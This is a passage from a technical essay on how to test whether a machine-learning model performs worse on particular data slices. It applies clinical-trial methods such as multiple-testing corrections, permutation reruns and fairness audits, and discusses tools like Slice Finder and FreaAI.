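The way a developer measures performance can also create a gap or hide one. Error rates, for instance, depend on how common the condition is. Suppose a model detects 80% of sick patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones, both inside and outside a slice. If half the patients in the slice are sick, the error rate there is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5%, or 12.5%. If a tenth of the patients outside the slice are sick, the error rate there is 6.5%. The gap is six percentage points, although the model is no worse at recognising either sick or healthy patients in the slice.

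Now suppose that only 2% of patients in the slice are sick and the model misses half of the sick patients. Its error rate in the slice is 5.9%, so it appears to perform slightly better there than in the complement.

Many medical studies use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, instead. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients a model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025, *SubROC*). A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5.

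AUC falls when a slice contains only patients with similar risks. Suppose a clinic has 2,000 older and 2,000 younger patients. Half of the older patients have a 70% risk of illness and half have an 80% risk. Half of the younger ones have a 10% risk and half have a 20% risk. A model that gives every patient exactly the right risk has an AUC of 0.83 for the whole clinic, but only 0.57 for the older patients and 0.60 for the younger ones. Most of the 0.83 comes from ranking older patients above younger ones, and an AUC calculated within one age group doesn't include those comparisons.

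Other common measures don't solve this. If the clinic flags everyone with a risk above 50%, it catches all of the older patients who fall ill and none of the younger ones.

The same thing seems to happen with real patients. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* evaluated a model on 199,961 patient visits and found an AUC of 0.77 overall but only 0.72 to 0.74 in each of the seven listed subgroups, such as patients with diabetes and those aged 70 or over. Patients within each subgroup probably vary less than patients overall, although the model may also work better for patients who belong to none of the subgroups. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a study by Pennells and colleagues in which a heart disease model's AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages.

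The cardiology study also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The score was 0.20 for patients with severe kidney disease and 0.12 for all patients. But the kidney patients' outcomes were harder to predict, because 42% of their visits led to an admission, which is closer to 50/50 than the overall rate of 17%. Predicting each group's average risk every time would have scored about 0.24 for the kidney patients and 0.14 overall. The model improved on these scores by about 18% and 14%, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the published scores.

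A more varied group of patients can hide a fault in the same way. In one scenario in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, the model's predictors were weaker in one of two populations, but the patients in that population were also more varied, which offset the drop in AUC. A test comparing the two AUCs therefore found no difference.

Siegl and colleagues try to remove such effects from their slice search by comparing each slice's AUC with that of 1,000 random subsets of the same size and share of sick patients. This is a sensible correction for prevalence, but it doesn't correct for how similar the patients in a slice are to each other. In the imaginary clinic, random subsets would have an AUC of about 0.83, so the search would report the older patients as a failure slice even though all the model's predictions are right.

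### When the cause doesn't matter

However, a performance gap can matter without being an interaction, because a missed collapsed lung harms the patient whether or not another model would have found it.

Doctors already reason this way about prognostic factors. Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, gives the example of chemotherapy for breast cancer. In women under 50, chemotherapy reduced the rate of recurrence by 37% if the cancer had reached the lymph nodes and by 36% if it hadn't, so there was practically no interaction on the relative scale. Among women aged 50 to 69, the relative benefit was if anything smaller when the cancer had reached the nodes. Yet chemotherapy prevented more recurrences in those women, about 1.6 a year per hundred against 0.8 in the others, because their cancer recurred more often. Cuzick argues that doctors would be wrong to ignore a strong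 prognostic factor just because it shows no interaction.

The same arithmetic applies to slices. If a second reader catches half of a model's mistakes, checking portable X-rays prevents 12 errors per hundred images, compared with 4.5 for other X-rays. The hospital can decide where to put the second reader without knowing why portable X-rays are harder, but it needs to know why before it spends money on retraining the model, because retraining doesn't improve image quality.

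| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One model's gap | Where does this model make the most mistakes? |
| Change in loss between two models within a slice | Which model is better for these users? |
| Interaction between model and slice | Do these users gain less than others from switching models? |
| Error above the estimated unavoidable minimum | How much could a better model help? |

Clinical trials' corrections for multiple tests work on any list of valid p-values, so a developer can use them with whichever of these quantities they choose. Trial statisticians' scepticism about surprising subgroups is harder to transfer, because it comes from experience with treatment effects, where "no difference" between subgroups is often close to the truth. Slices nearly always differ somewhat in difficulty, so the true gap is rarely exactly zero, and with enough data almost any slice would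 have a statistically significant gap in one direction or the other. A developer therefore learns little from rejecting the null hypothesis of no gap in a very large test set, and would do better to test whether the gap exceeds the tolerance.

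## Correcting for many tests when the slices are listed in advance

The argument for borrowing trial methods depends on someone being able to list the candidate slices, so that a statistician can compute the rate of false reports. The rate is easiest to compute when a developer writes the list before anyone has looked at the model's errors, as with the 800 slices built from 20 yes/no attributes. Simple statistical corrections work for such a list, but the people who build slice-finding tools have often left these corrections out, or undermined them by filtering the slices beforehand.

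### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false report among all the candidate slices. If developers hold it to 5%, about 95 searches in 100 will produce no false failure slices. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reports that are false, counted as zero when nothing is reported. At a rate of 5%, a list of 100 slices will contain about five false ones on average.

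The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal when a model has no real failures, because every reported failure is then false. If the model has many, the false discovery rate is much easier to control, because it limits the expected share of reports that are false, and a list with more real failures can include more false ones without exceeding that limit.

Karmakar, Heller and Rosset (2025), in *The Bottom-Up Approach for Powerful Testing with FWER Control*, associate the family-wise error rate with fields such as clinical trials and particle physics, where a single false claim is unacceptable. A developer who wants a list of slices to investigate can usually tolerate a few false entries. But the false discovery rate is an average over many searches, and overlapping slices tend to produce their false positives together, so a developer may get many clean lists and then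 one that is mostly false.

### Four corrections

Bonferroni's correction divides the error limit by the number of tests. With a 5% limit and 800 slices, a slice is reported only if its p-value is at most 0.05/800, or 0.0000625. The chance of at least one false report is no more than the sum of the chances for each slice, which is at most 5%, however much the slices overlap.

For a slice of 2,500 examples, where the standard error is 0.69 points, the measured gap needed for significance rises from about 1.1 points to 2.7. The 1.5-point gap that was significant for a single suspected slice is no longer significant. The real gap now has to be about 3.2 points, instead of 1.7, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

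After that, the measured gap needed rises slowly as candidates are added. Allowing three attributes per slice would increase the family to 9,920 candidates but raise the gap needed only to 3.1 points. Developers therefore lose little by counting every slice that anyone examined, including the ones they dropped.

Small slices suffer more. In a slice of 100 examples, the standard error formula suggests that a gap of 11.6 points would be enough. But the formula relies on the normal curve, which is inaccurate this far from the centre. An exact calculation requires 24 errors where chance would produce about 10, a gap of 14 points. (With an error rate of 10%, the probability of 23 or more errors is about 0.0001, which is still too high, and that of 24 or more is about 0.00004.)

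Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/800. If that slice passes, it compares the next smallest with 0.05/799, then the next with 0.05/798, and so on until one fails. Karmakar and colleagues give an example with two tests and p-values of 0.02 and 0.04. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.025 for both, so only the first passes. With Holm's method both pass, because the cut-off for the second test is 0.05 once the first has passed.

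Holm's method keeps the same 5% guarantee. Suppose 795 of the 800 slices have no real gap. When the method reaches the first of these, at most five slices have passed, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/795. The chance that any of the 795 has a p-value below this cut-off is at most 5%. Holm's method is never worse than Bonferroni's, but it is hardly any better when only a few of the 800 slices are real failures.

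The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It also sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, but it compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/800. It then finds the largest p-value below its cut-off and reports that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value.

Here are the six smallest p-values from an invented search, in units of one in 100,000. All the others are above their cut-offs.

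| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.25 | 6.26 | 12.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.25 | 6.27 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 27 | 6.25 | 6.27 | 25.00 |
| 5 | 30 | 6.25 | 6.28 | 31.25 |
| 6 | 90 | 6.25 | 6.29 | 37.50 |

Bonferroni and Holm each flag two slices, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags five. The fourth slice misses its own cut-off, but Benjamini–Hochberg still flags it because the fifth meets its cut-off.

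A shared-permutation maximum test can take advantage of the overlap between slices, which Bonferroni's correction ignores. The developer shuffles the model's errors across the examples, as described earlier, and uses each shuffle for all 800 slices, which preserves their overlap. For each shuffle, the developer records the largest gap in any slice, measured in standard errors. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the cut-off for every slice is the value that this largest gap exceeded in only 5% of the shuffles.

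The maximum test's advantage over Bonferroni's correction depends on how much the slices duplicate one another. If the 20 attributes were ten pairs of duplicates, such as "retired" and "draws a pension" in a town where the two always go together, there would be only 200 distinct slices, and the gap needed in a slice of 2,500 would fall from 2.7 points to 2.4. With unrelated attributes, the maximum test is barely better.

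Shuffling also assumes that slices with the same average loss have the same distribution of losses. That is true of right/wrong errors but not of log loss, which can vary far more in one slice than in another with the same average.

Karmakar and colleagues construct stronger methods than Holm's for limiting the family-wise error rate, and find substantial gains in simulations with five or ten hypotheses. But their methods assume that the p-values are independent, or at least that their dependence is known and symmetrical, and p-values from overlapping slices meet neither condition.

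### Slice Finder's guarantee

Slice Finder is a useful historical case because Chung and colleagues took multiple testing seriously when they built it. They describe each slice by a few conditions, such as "country = Germany and sex = male", and prefer slices with few conditions and many examples. The candidates form a lattice, a hierarchy in which adding a condition to a slice leads to a smaller slice below it. The search works down from the top:

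1. Calculate an effect size for every slice with one condition.
2. Put the slices whose effect size reaches a threshold in a queue, largest first.
3. Test each slice in the queue for significance and report those that pass.
4. Add one more condition to the slices that failed either check, skip anything inside a reported slice, and repeat the process.
5. Stop after reporting as many slices as the user asked for.

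The significance test is Welch's t-test. With n examples in the slice and m in the complement, it uses

t = (average loss in slice − average loss in complement) / √(variance in slice / n + variance in complement / m)

Welch's version allows the two variances to differ, which they usually do when a model performs badly on a slice. The effect size leaves out the numbers of examples:

effect size = √2 × (average loss in slice − average loss in complement) / √(variance in slice + variance in complement)

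A common rule of thumb treats an effect size of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Chung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in several experiments. If a model is wrong 10% of the time outside the slice, it would have to be wrong about 25% of the time inside the slice to reach that threshold. The threshold works like a tolerance, except that users can move it with a slider after seeing the results.

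Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg require the total number of tests, which isn't known in advance when a search stops early. Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, a method by the statisticians Foster and Stine that treats the error limit as a budget. The search starts with, say, 0.05 of "alpha-wealth". Under the standard rule, a test at level a reduces this wealth by a/(1 − a) if the result is not significant, and increases it, typically by 0.05, if the result is significant.

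The aim is to limit the expected number of false reports divided by the expected number of all reports. Chung and colleagues' version of this guarantee can't hold for a model with no failures, since every report would be false and the ratio would be 100%. Foster and Stine avoid the problem by adding a constant to the denominator.

Chung and colleagues chose a policy called "best-foot-forward", which risks all the wealth on every test. They reason that the search tests the largest slices first and that these are the most likely to be real. With wealth of 0.05, the first test is at a level of 4.8%. If the slice fails this test, the wealth drops to zero and the search can't report any later slice, however bad. If ten slices in a row pass, the wealth grows to 0.55 and the next test is at a level of 35%, which is far too lenient. Chung and colleagues give no formula for updating the wealth, and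 their software may hold some back, but then it isn't following the policy they describe.

A more basic problem is that Slice Finder filters slices by effect size and then tests the remaining ones on the same examples. Every correction assumes that a slice with no real gap has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. This is true across all slices with no real gap, but the chance is higher among those that pass the filter, because they were selected for already looking bad on those examples.

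Suppose that none of the 800 slices has a real gap and that a tool tests only those whose measured gap is more than one standard error above zero. About 127 slices pass this filter. A 5% test then flags 40 of them, or about 32%, when it should flag six. The same 40 would have been significant without the filter, because none of the slices it removed would have been.

Bonferroni's correction goes wrong in the same way if the tool divides by 127 instead of 800. The expected number of false reports is then about 0.3 instead of 0.05. The tool can fix this by dividing by 800 or by recalculating the p-values to allow for the filter. Both give exactly the same cut-off, so filtering gains nothing. Filtering by size is harmless, though, so a developer can drop every slice with fewer than 100 examples before looking at the errors and correct only for those that remain.

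Slice Finder's threshold is far stricter than one standard error for all but the smallest slices. If the variances are similar and the complement is large, t is roughly the effect size times √n for a slice of n examples. At a threshold of 0.4, any slice of 17 or more examples that meets the threshold will also pass a 5% test. In a slice of 100, the threshold amounts to four standard errors, which about one in 30,000 slices with no real gap would reach by chance. Slice Finder's large slices are therefore probably real, but because of the threshold rather than alpha-investing. Among slices of 20 with no real gap, nearly 4% would pass both the threshold and the test.

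Chung and colleagues tried the tool on census records of about 30,000 people, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The first slice it found was the 14,065 married people, with an effect size of 0.58. That gap is about 50 standard errors, so it would remain significant after any correction for the number of tests. Married people's incomes may simply be harder to predict, though. The tool also found a slice of 94 people with a recorded capital gain of exactly $3,103 and another of 67 people with a gain of $4,386. Both gaps are at least five standard errors.

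Nobody knows the true failure slices in census data, so Chung and colleagues planted some by flipping half the labels, on average, in randomly chosen slices. The lattice search recovered these better than a decision tree or clustering did. But in this experiment they assumed that every slice was statistically significant, so it says nothing about false discovery control. They compared the corrections separately. Alpha-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg had more power than Bonferroni and, it seems, a higher false discovery rate, as theory would predict. (Their text contradicts itself about Bonferroni's.)

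Later developers didn't always go this far. Liu, Rosen and Suganthan's *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a Google tool that handles much larger datasets and keeps any slice with a p-value below 0.01. On census data it tested 63,861 candidates. If none had a real gap, about 640 would still pass that threshold by chance, and about 320 of those would show worse performance. The tool reported 303 after dropping slices contained in other reported slices, so the length of the list isn't evidence that the model has any failures. A faster search that examined fewer than half as many candidates reported 374. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in their significance test.

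### Fourteen right out of 21

Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021), in *FreaAI*, present an IBM slice finder with a test that suits small slices better. They trained a model on German credit records, and it classified 230 of 300 test records (76.7%) correctly. In a slice defined by one category of credit history, it classified 14 of 21 (66.7%) correctly.

They compare the slice with a random draw. If someone picked 21 of the 300 records blindly, they would expect 16.1 correct ones. The probability of x correct ones is

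C(230, x) × C(70, 21 − x) / C(300, 21)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding this up for every x from 0 to 14 gives a p-value of 0.193. Nearly one random draw in five would look at least as bad, even though the slice's accuracy is ten points below the overall figure. For significance at the 5% level, the model would have to get 12 or fewer right.

Ackerman and colleagues say that a slice twice as large with the same accuracy, 28 of 42, would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. This seems to be a mistake, as the formula gives 0.076. The slice would have to be about three times its original size to be significant.

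The FreaAI paper doesn't correct for multiple tests and leaves that for future work. On the credit data, one of its two search methods produced 639 candidates, of which 185 had p-values below 0.05. With Bonferroni's correction for 639 tests, a slice of 21 records would need seven or fewer correct predictions to be significant. Even that threshold wouldn't be strict enough, because FreaAI tests only slices whose accuracy is already well below the overall figure, by default at least four points under the bottom of the overall figure's confidence interval. After this filtering, 107 of the 108 candidates that the other search method found in a larger set of census records passed the significance test.

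Ackerman and colleagues call the p-value an initial sanity check and believe that slices that fail it are "definitely not worth investigating further". That is too confident for small slices, because getting 14 of 21 right is quite compatible with chance but just as compatible with a real drop of ten points.

### Flagging and certifying

Showing that a slice is bad requires a different test from showing that it is acceptable. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a method for each. Flagging a group means reporting that the model does worse on it by more than a tolerance, while certifying a group usually means showing that the model performs adequately on it. Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate for flags and the stricter family-wise error rate for certificates, because they consider a false certificate of fairness more serious than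 a false flag.

Disparity here is a group's average loss minus a target, usually the average loss over all examples. With that target, the disparity is smaller than the gap between the group and the remaining examples. For a slice with a quarter of the examples, a disparity of five points corresponds to a gap of 6.7 points.

For certificates, they calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once by means of the bootstrap, which imitates the luck of sampling by drawing new samples from the test set:

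1. Draw a sample as large as the test set, with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate every group's disparity in this sample and subtract its disparity in the original test set.
3. Scale these differences to allow for group size and record the largest.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest difference stays below in 95% of the samples.
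5. Convert this value back to each group's scale and subtract it from the group's measured disparity.

The results are lower bounds on the real disparities, and with enough data the chance that any of them is wrong is about 5%. Upper bounds, which a developer needs to show that a slice isn't too bad, work the same way with the signs reversed. Like the shared-permutation test, the method takes the largest value over overlapping groups. But the new samples keep any real disparities, which shuffling would remove, so the bounds work with any tolerance.

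Scaling matters because the estimated disparities of tiny groups vary so much that they would otherwise set the margin for every group. Cherian and Candès's first version of the scaling gives useless bounds for all but the largest groups. Their second version gives each group a margin closer to what its own standard error would suggest, but slightly loosens the bounds for the largest groups.

They tried this on simulated data with a model that outputs a range of values meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input, which ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the model's ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1. The bounds are less reliable with little data. In another simulation, the bounds should all have held at once 90% of the time, but with 400 examples or fewer they did so only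 81–85% of the time.

Cherian and Candès flag groups by testing the null hypothesis that a group's disparity is no larger than the tolerance. They use the bootstrap to estimate each group's standard error and calculate a p-value from how far the measured disparity lies above the tolerance. Then they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values. Under this null hypothesis, a trivial gap doesn't count as a discovery, however large the test set.

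Suppose a developer sets a tolerance of five points for the gap in a slice of 2,500 examples and tests whether the gap is above or below it, using Bonferroni's correction for 800 slices in each direction. If the real gap is five points, the standard error is about 0.76 points. The developer flags the slice if the measured gap is above about 7.9 points and certifies it as within tolerance if the gap is below about 2.1. Anything in between remains undecided, a result that a tool with a single list of "problem slices" cannot report.

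Cherian and Candès applied their methods to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They divided 6,781 defendants into 58 groups by race, sex, age and combinations of these (they give 48 groups in a later passage). They looked for groups whose false positive rate (the share labelled high-risk among defendants who did not reoffend within two years) was more than five percentage points above average. They limited the false discovery rate to 10%.

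Earlier work had found a high false positive rate among African-American defendants. Cherian and Candès traced this to younger defendants in that group and also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25, which a comparison by race alone would have missed.

They also looked at positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who go on to reoffend. They flagged three groups as more than five points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so these may be three views of one problem. The false discovery rate has this weakness in any family of overlapping slices. If a list contains 19 overlapping slices from one real failure and one unrelated false slice, only 5% of the reports are false, even though one of the two problems the developer has to investigate isn't real.

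Overlap can also affect whether the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds, because the standard proof requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a particular way. Cherian and Candès prove that overlapping groups meet this condition if the loss is right/wrong and the target is known in advance. Their proof doesn't cover gaps between a slice and its complement. The gap for "over 80" is minus the gap for "80 or under", so one slice looks good whenever the other looks bad.

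They expect the procedure to work anyway. In 1,000 simulated audits of an income model, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% limit, even for tasks that broke the proof's assumptions. A more cautious version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any kind of dependence between the tests, but for 800 slices it divides every cut-off by about 7.3, so it would flag nothing in the invented search above.

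### Audits without resampling

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood. This method reweights the existing examples instead of drawing new samples. To test whether a group's disparity could be five points, it finds the weights closest to equal that make the weighted disparity exactly five. The further these weights are from equal, the stronger the evidence against a disparity of five points.

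*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared empirical likelihood with the simpler of Cherian and Candès's bootstrap methods. In simulations with two to ten separate groups, regions meant to contain the true disparities 95% of the time did so 94–95% of the time with empirical likelihood and 89–93% of the time with the bootstrap. A simulation with ten groups of 400 examples each took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with empirical likelihood and about two seconds with a simplified version.

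The method's speed would help in a search of 800 slices, but its joint test doesn't work for such a list. The test requires every group to add new information. If the list contains "over 80" and also its two halves, those who came by ambulance and those who didn't, the whole adds nothing to the halves when there are no real gaps. The method can still test the slices one at a time and apply Benjamini–Hochberg, but Tang and colleagues prove that this controls false flags only for groups that don't overlap.

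Their certificate is also much weaker. They certify a model as fair whenever the test fails to find a significant disparity, whereas Cherian and Candès require evidence that any disparity is within the tolerance. With a test like the one in the running example, a slice of 100 examples with a real gap of five points would get a certificate about half the time, and a company could raise that chance by testing on less data.

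The second paper, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), drops this rule and uses a tolerance null. Confusingly, "certification" here means proving that a group exceeds the tolerance. For screening, where missing a real problem is worse than raising a false alarm, the paper provides a separate, more sensitive test.

Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 separate groups with about 38 examples each and used Benjamini–Hochberg with a 5% limit. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, the most sensitive screening test found 58% of them, and on average 16% of its flags were false. The certification test found 19% of them, and 4% of its flags were false. But when every group was exactly at the tolerance, the screening test raised at least one false flag in 90% of audits, against 5% for certification. Tang and colleagues don't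 claim any error control for screening. It accepts more false flags in order to miss fewer real failures, as the European Medicines Agency does with loose cut-offs for exploratory subgroups.

Both teams also used COMPAS data to compare reoffending rates among African-American and white defendants, both labelled high-risk. Cherian and Candès concluded with 90% confidence that the African-American defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend. Tang and colleagues' certification test raised this bound to 2.51 points, which they present as a stronger certificate. But their method treats the white defendants' rate as exact, although it is estimated from the same data. Including the uncertainty in that estimate would roughly double the standard error and lower the bound to little more than one point.

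## Correcting for a search that chooses its own slices

To use Bonferroni's correction, a developer needs to know how many slices the search considered. Many search tools have no such number. A decision tree, for instance, tries every cut-off on every attribute, splits the examples at the best one, and then searches each part in the same way, so what it examines in the second round depends on the errors it found in the first. For such tools, the argument for borrowing trial methods therefore assumes that a statistician can reproduce the part luck played in selecting the winning slice.

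Correcting only for the slices that the search reports is too lenient, for the same reason as correcting only for those that pass a filter. If a tool reports the ten lowest p-values from the 800 slices in the running example, none of which has a real gap, about four will be below 0.005, the Bonferroni cut-off for ten tests. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senn and Harrell, who compare this sort of practice to a gambler writing "first past the post" on the betting slip instead of a horse's name.

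### Rerunning the search

The remedy is to find out how good a winner the same search produces when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the search on the real test set and record the best slice's score, such as its gap in standard errors.
2. Shuffle the losses across the examples but leave the attributes where they are.
3. Run the entire search again, including every choice that depends on the losses, such as cut-offs and filters. Record the best score.
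4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say N.
5. Count the shuffled winners that score at least as high as the real one, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (N + 1).

If 30 of 999 shuffled winners match or beat the real one, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031. Adding one to both numbers counts the real run as one of the possible shuffles, so the p-value can never be zero.

A small example shows why the whole search has to be repeated. Suppose a model is wrong about three of ten patients, and the developer has five measurements for each patient, including age and weight. The search tries every cut-off on every measurement and counts the patients on each side as a slice, which makes 90 slices. It reports the three oldest patients, because the model was wrong about all three and right about everyone else.

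There are 120 ways to place three errors among ten patients. If the developer had suspected the three oldest from the start, the p-value would be 1/120, or 0.008. But the search would have found an equally perfect slice if the errors had fallen on the three youngest, the three heaviest or the three lightest. With five measurements there are ten such groups (if no two coincide), so the right p-value is 10/120, or 0.083.

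Correcting for the one reported slice would leave the p-value at 0.008. Correcting for all 90 would raise it to 0.75, but that correction is much too strict, because only the ten slices with exactly three patients could produce such a low p-value.

Trial statisticians also compare their best result with the best result from data without a real pattern. *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots* (Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz, 2026) does this for 1,408 overlapping subgroups, built from 19 patient traits in simulated data that mimic a heart disease trial. It estimates each patient's treatment effect, subtracts the average, and randomly reverses the sign of the result instead of shuffling. Each patient's deviation keeps its size, so a subgroup with erratic results stays erratic. For slices, this would help with log loss, which doesn't suit plain shuffling.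 However, the paper's subgroup boundaries don't depend on the outcomes. A search that fits its cut-offs to the losses would have to choose them again in every randomized copy.

Computer scientists who study subgroup discovery use a similar method, the distribution of false discoveries, which Duivesteijn and Knobbe proposed in 2011. In *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics*, Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it to check a search for groups of people who survive unusually long or short times. They repeat the search on shuffled copies of the data, then calculate how many standard deviations the best subgroup's score in the real data lies above the average best score in the shuffled copies. They convert this z-score into a p-value using the normal curve, and apply Bonferroni's correction if they report several subgroups.

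The z-score needs fewer reruns than counting, but the normal curve fits winners badly because their distribution has a long upper tail. With 800 independent slices, the shuffled winners average about 3.2 standard errors, with a standard deviation of 0.36. A real winner at 4.3 standard errors would get a p-value of about 0.001 from its z-score, but the true probability of a shuffled winner scoring at least that high is about 0.007. Counting avoids this problem and makes the extra Bonferroni correction unnecessary, since a slice that scores above the shuffled winner in 95% of the reruns also scores above every other slice in those reruns.

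A low p-value from this procedure means that the winner is probably not just luck, but the search may still have drawn the slice's boundaries incorrectly. If a model fails on everyone over 80, the search may report "over 80 and admitted by ambulance" because those patients happened to look worst, and this slice will pass easily. Shuffling also removes every gap, so it can't test whether a slice's gap exceeds a tolerance.

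### Searches for patient subgroups

Ilya Lipkovich and colleagues introduced a well-known search for trials, SIDES, in *Subgroup identification based on differential effect search* (2011). It looks for patients who benefit unusually strongly from a treatment. For each trait, it tries every way of splitting the patients in two and picks the split with the lowest value of

p = 2 × min{ 1 − Φ(Z₁), 1 − Φ(Z₂) }

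Z₁ and Z₂ are the treatment effects in the two halves, measured in standard errors, and Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Z. If the effects are 2.5 and 0.4 standard errors, p is 2 × 0.0062, or about 0.012. The factor of two allows for choosing the half with the larger effect.

McIsaac and colleagues, who used SIDES to study mental health in young Canadians, describe the remaining steps. The search adjusts each trait's p-value for the number of possible splits, since traits with many values would otherwise have an unfair advantage. It keeps the best five traits and continues splitting only subgroups that clearly improve on the group they came from. A subgroup can involve at most three traits. Finally, the search calculates an adjusted p-value by resampling. In a trial, this means repeatedly shuffling the treatment labels, rerunning the search, and counting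 how often the best subgroup in the shuffled data has a p-value at least as low as that of the subgroup found in the original data.

SIDEScreen, which Lipkovich and Dmitrienko published in 2014, adds a first stage to SIDES for data with many traits. It runs SIDES once to score how much each trait contributes to the promising subgroups, discards the low-scoring traits, and runs SIDES again on the rest. One version sets the cutoff by checking how high the best score gets in shuffled data. Both stages use the outcomes, so the reruns that correct for the search have to include both stages.

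Shuffling the treatment labels can mislead trialists because it removes the drug's effect altogether. If the drug helps everyone equally, many subgroups in the real trial will show larger effects than the best subgroups in the shuffled data, even though none benefits more than the others. To avoid this problem, McIsaac and colleagues subtracted the large overall difference between boys and girls from the difference in each subgroup before testing.

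A slice search on one model doesn't have this problem, because shuffling the losses leaves the model's average loss unchanged and removes only the differences between slices. A developer comparing two models can also avoid it by shuffling the differences between their losses.

SIDES has also produced too many false positives in at least one comparison. In *Subgroup analysis methods for time-to-event outcomes in heterogeneous randomized controlled trials* (2024), SIDES found differences between subgroups in 12.5% of simulated trials that had none. Testing each trait separately for an interaction was among the best methods for detecting real differences.

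In *Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) calibrate a much longer procedure. They build many decision trees to measure how similar patients are, cluster the patients, and use another tree to turn the clusters into simple rules. They then run an interaction test on the resulting subgroups. They repeat this for different numbers of clusters and keep the lowest p-value.

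To find out how low that p-value needs to be, they repeatedly ran the whole procedure on data without any real interaction and recorded the lowest p-value from each run. For a trial of panitumumab, a colorectal cancer drug, they created this data by shuffling the treatment labels 1,000 times. Only 5% of the shuffled runs had a lowest p-value below 0.006, so that became the cut-off. The search was prone enough to false positives to need a cut-off that low even with only three traits to choose from (age, general fitness and whether the tumour had a KRAS mutation). On the real data, it found that the drug helped patients without the mutation, as doctors already knew.

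Li and colleagues' shuffling also removes the drug's overall effect. In their simulations, the lowest p-values had similar distributions whether the drug did nothing or helped everyone equally, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the right error rate in general.

Rerunning a search can't reproduce the decisions that people make along the way. *Application of structured statistical analyses to identify a biomarker* (Gottlow, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes how AstraZeneca looked for asthma patients who would benefit from the drug tralokinumab. SIDES identified patients with more than 32.3 parts per billion of nitric oxide in their breath. The researchers then compared other cut-offs and settled on 37. Before seeing the trial's results, they had practised on simulated trials, with a clinical team interpreting the output without knowing the true answer. Hundreds of these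 rehearsals could show how often a team chooses a false subgroup, but AstraZeneca used them to improve the team's decisions. In a second trial, tralokinumab did not significantly reduce asthma attacks in patients above the new cut-off.

### Guarantees without reruns

Some methods choose a subgroup from the data and provide a guarantee about it without reruns. Müller and colleagues set a target in advance and look for a subgroup in which every type of patient has an expected outcome above it. With an error limit of 5%, there is a 95% chance that the selected subgroup meets this condition. Testing a subgroup's average supports a weaker claim, because the average can be good even if some patients do badly.

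One of their methods assumes that the outcome moves in only one direction as a trait increases. Suppose a language model's error rate never falls as questions get longer, and a developer wants to find the lengths at which it is wrong at least half the time. The method starts with the longest question in the test set. If the true error rate at that length were below 50%, it would be below 50% for all shorter questions too, and a long run of errors would be unlikely. With a 10% error limit, the method accepts the longest question if the model gets the five longest all wrong, or eight of the nine longest, or 64 of the 100 longest. It then removes that question and repeats the test for the next longest, until a test fails. Because it stops there, it needs no correction for the number of lengths it tests.

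The guarantee depends on the assumption. Müller and colleagues cite a proof that, for traits measured on a continuous scale, a method that controls errors under all circumstances will usually select almost nobody. They offer a second method that assumes a standard regression model describes the outcome, but a developer rarely knows that an AI model's errors satisfy either assumption.

In *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, Gui, Small and Ren (2026) hide part of the data instead. They pair each treated person with a similar untreated person and calculate the difference in outcome. The analyst can see the size of each difference but not which person did better. If the treatment has no effect, the hidden answers are like coin flips, which the visible data cannot predict. The method can also allow for biased coins, in case the pairs differ in unmeasured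 ways. The analyst can therefore use the visible data to choose subgroups and test them on the hidden part, with a limit on the false discovery rate.

This idea would suit a comparison of two AI models. A developer could look at the examples on which the models disagree, without seeing which model was right, and choose slices by any method, even intuition. Revealing which model was right would then give a fair test of whether one model is better in each slice. This wouldn't help with a single model's performance gap, because the method depends on hiding which of two models was right.

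### FairTree

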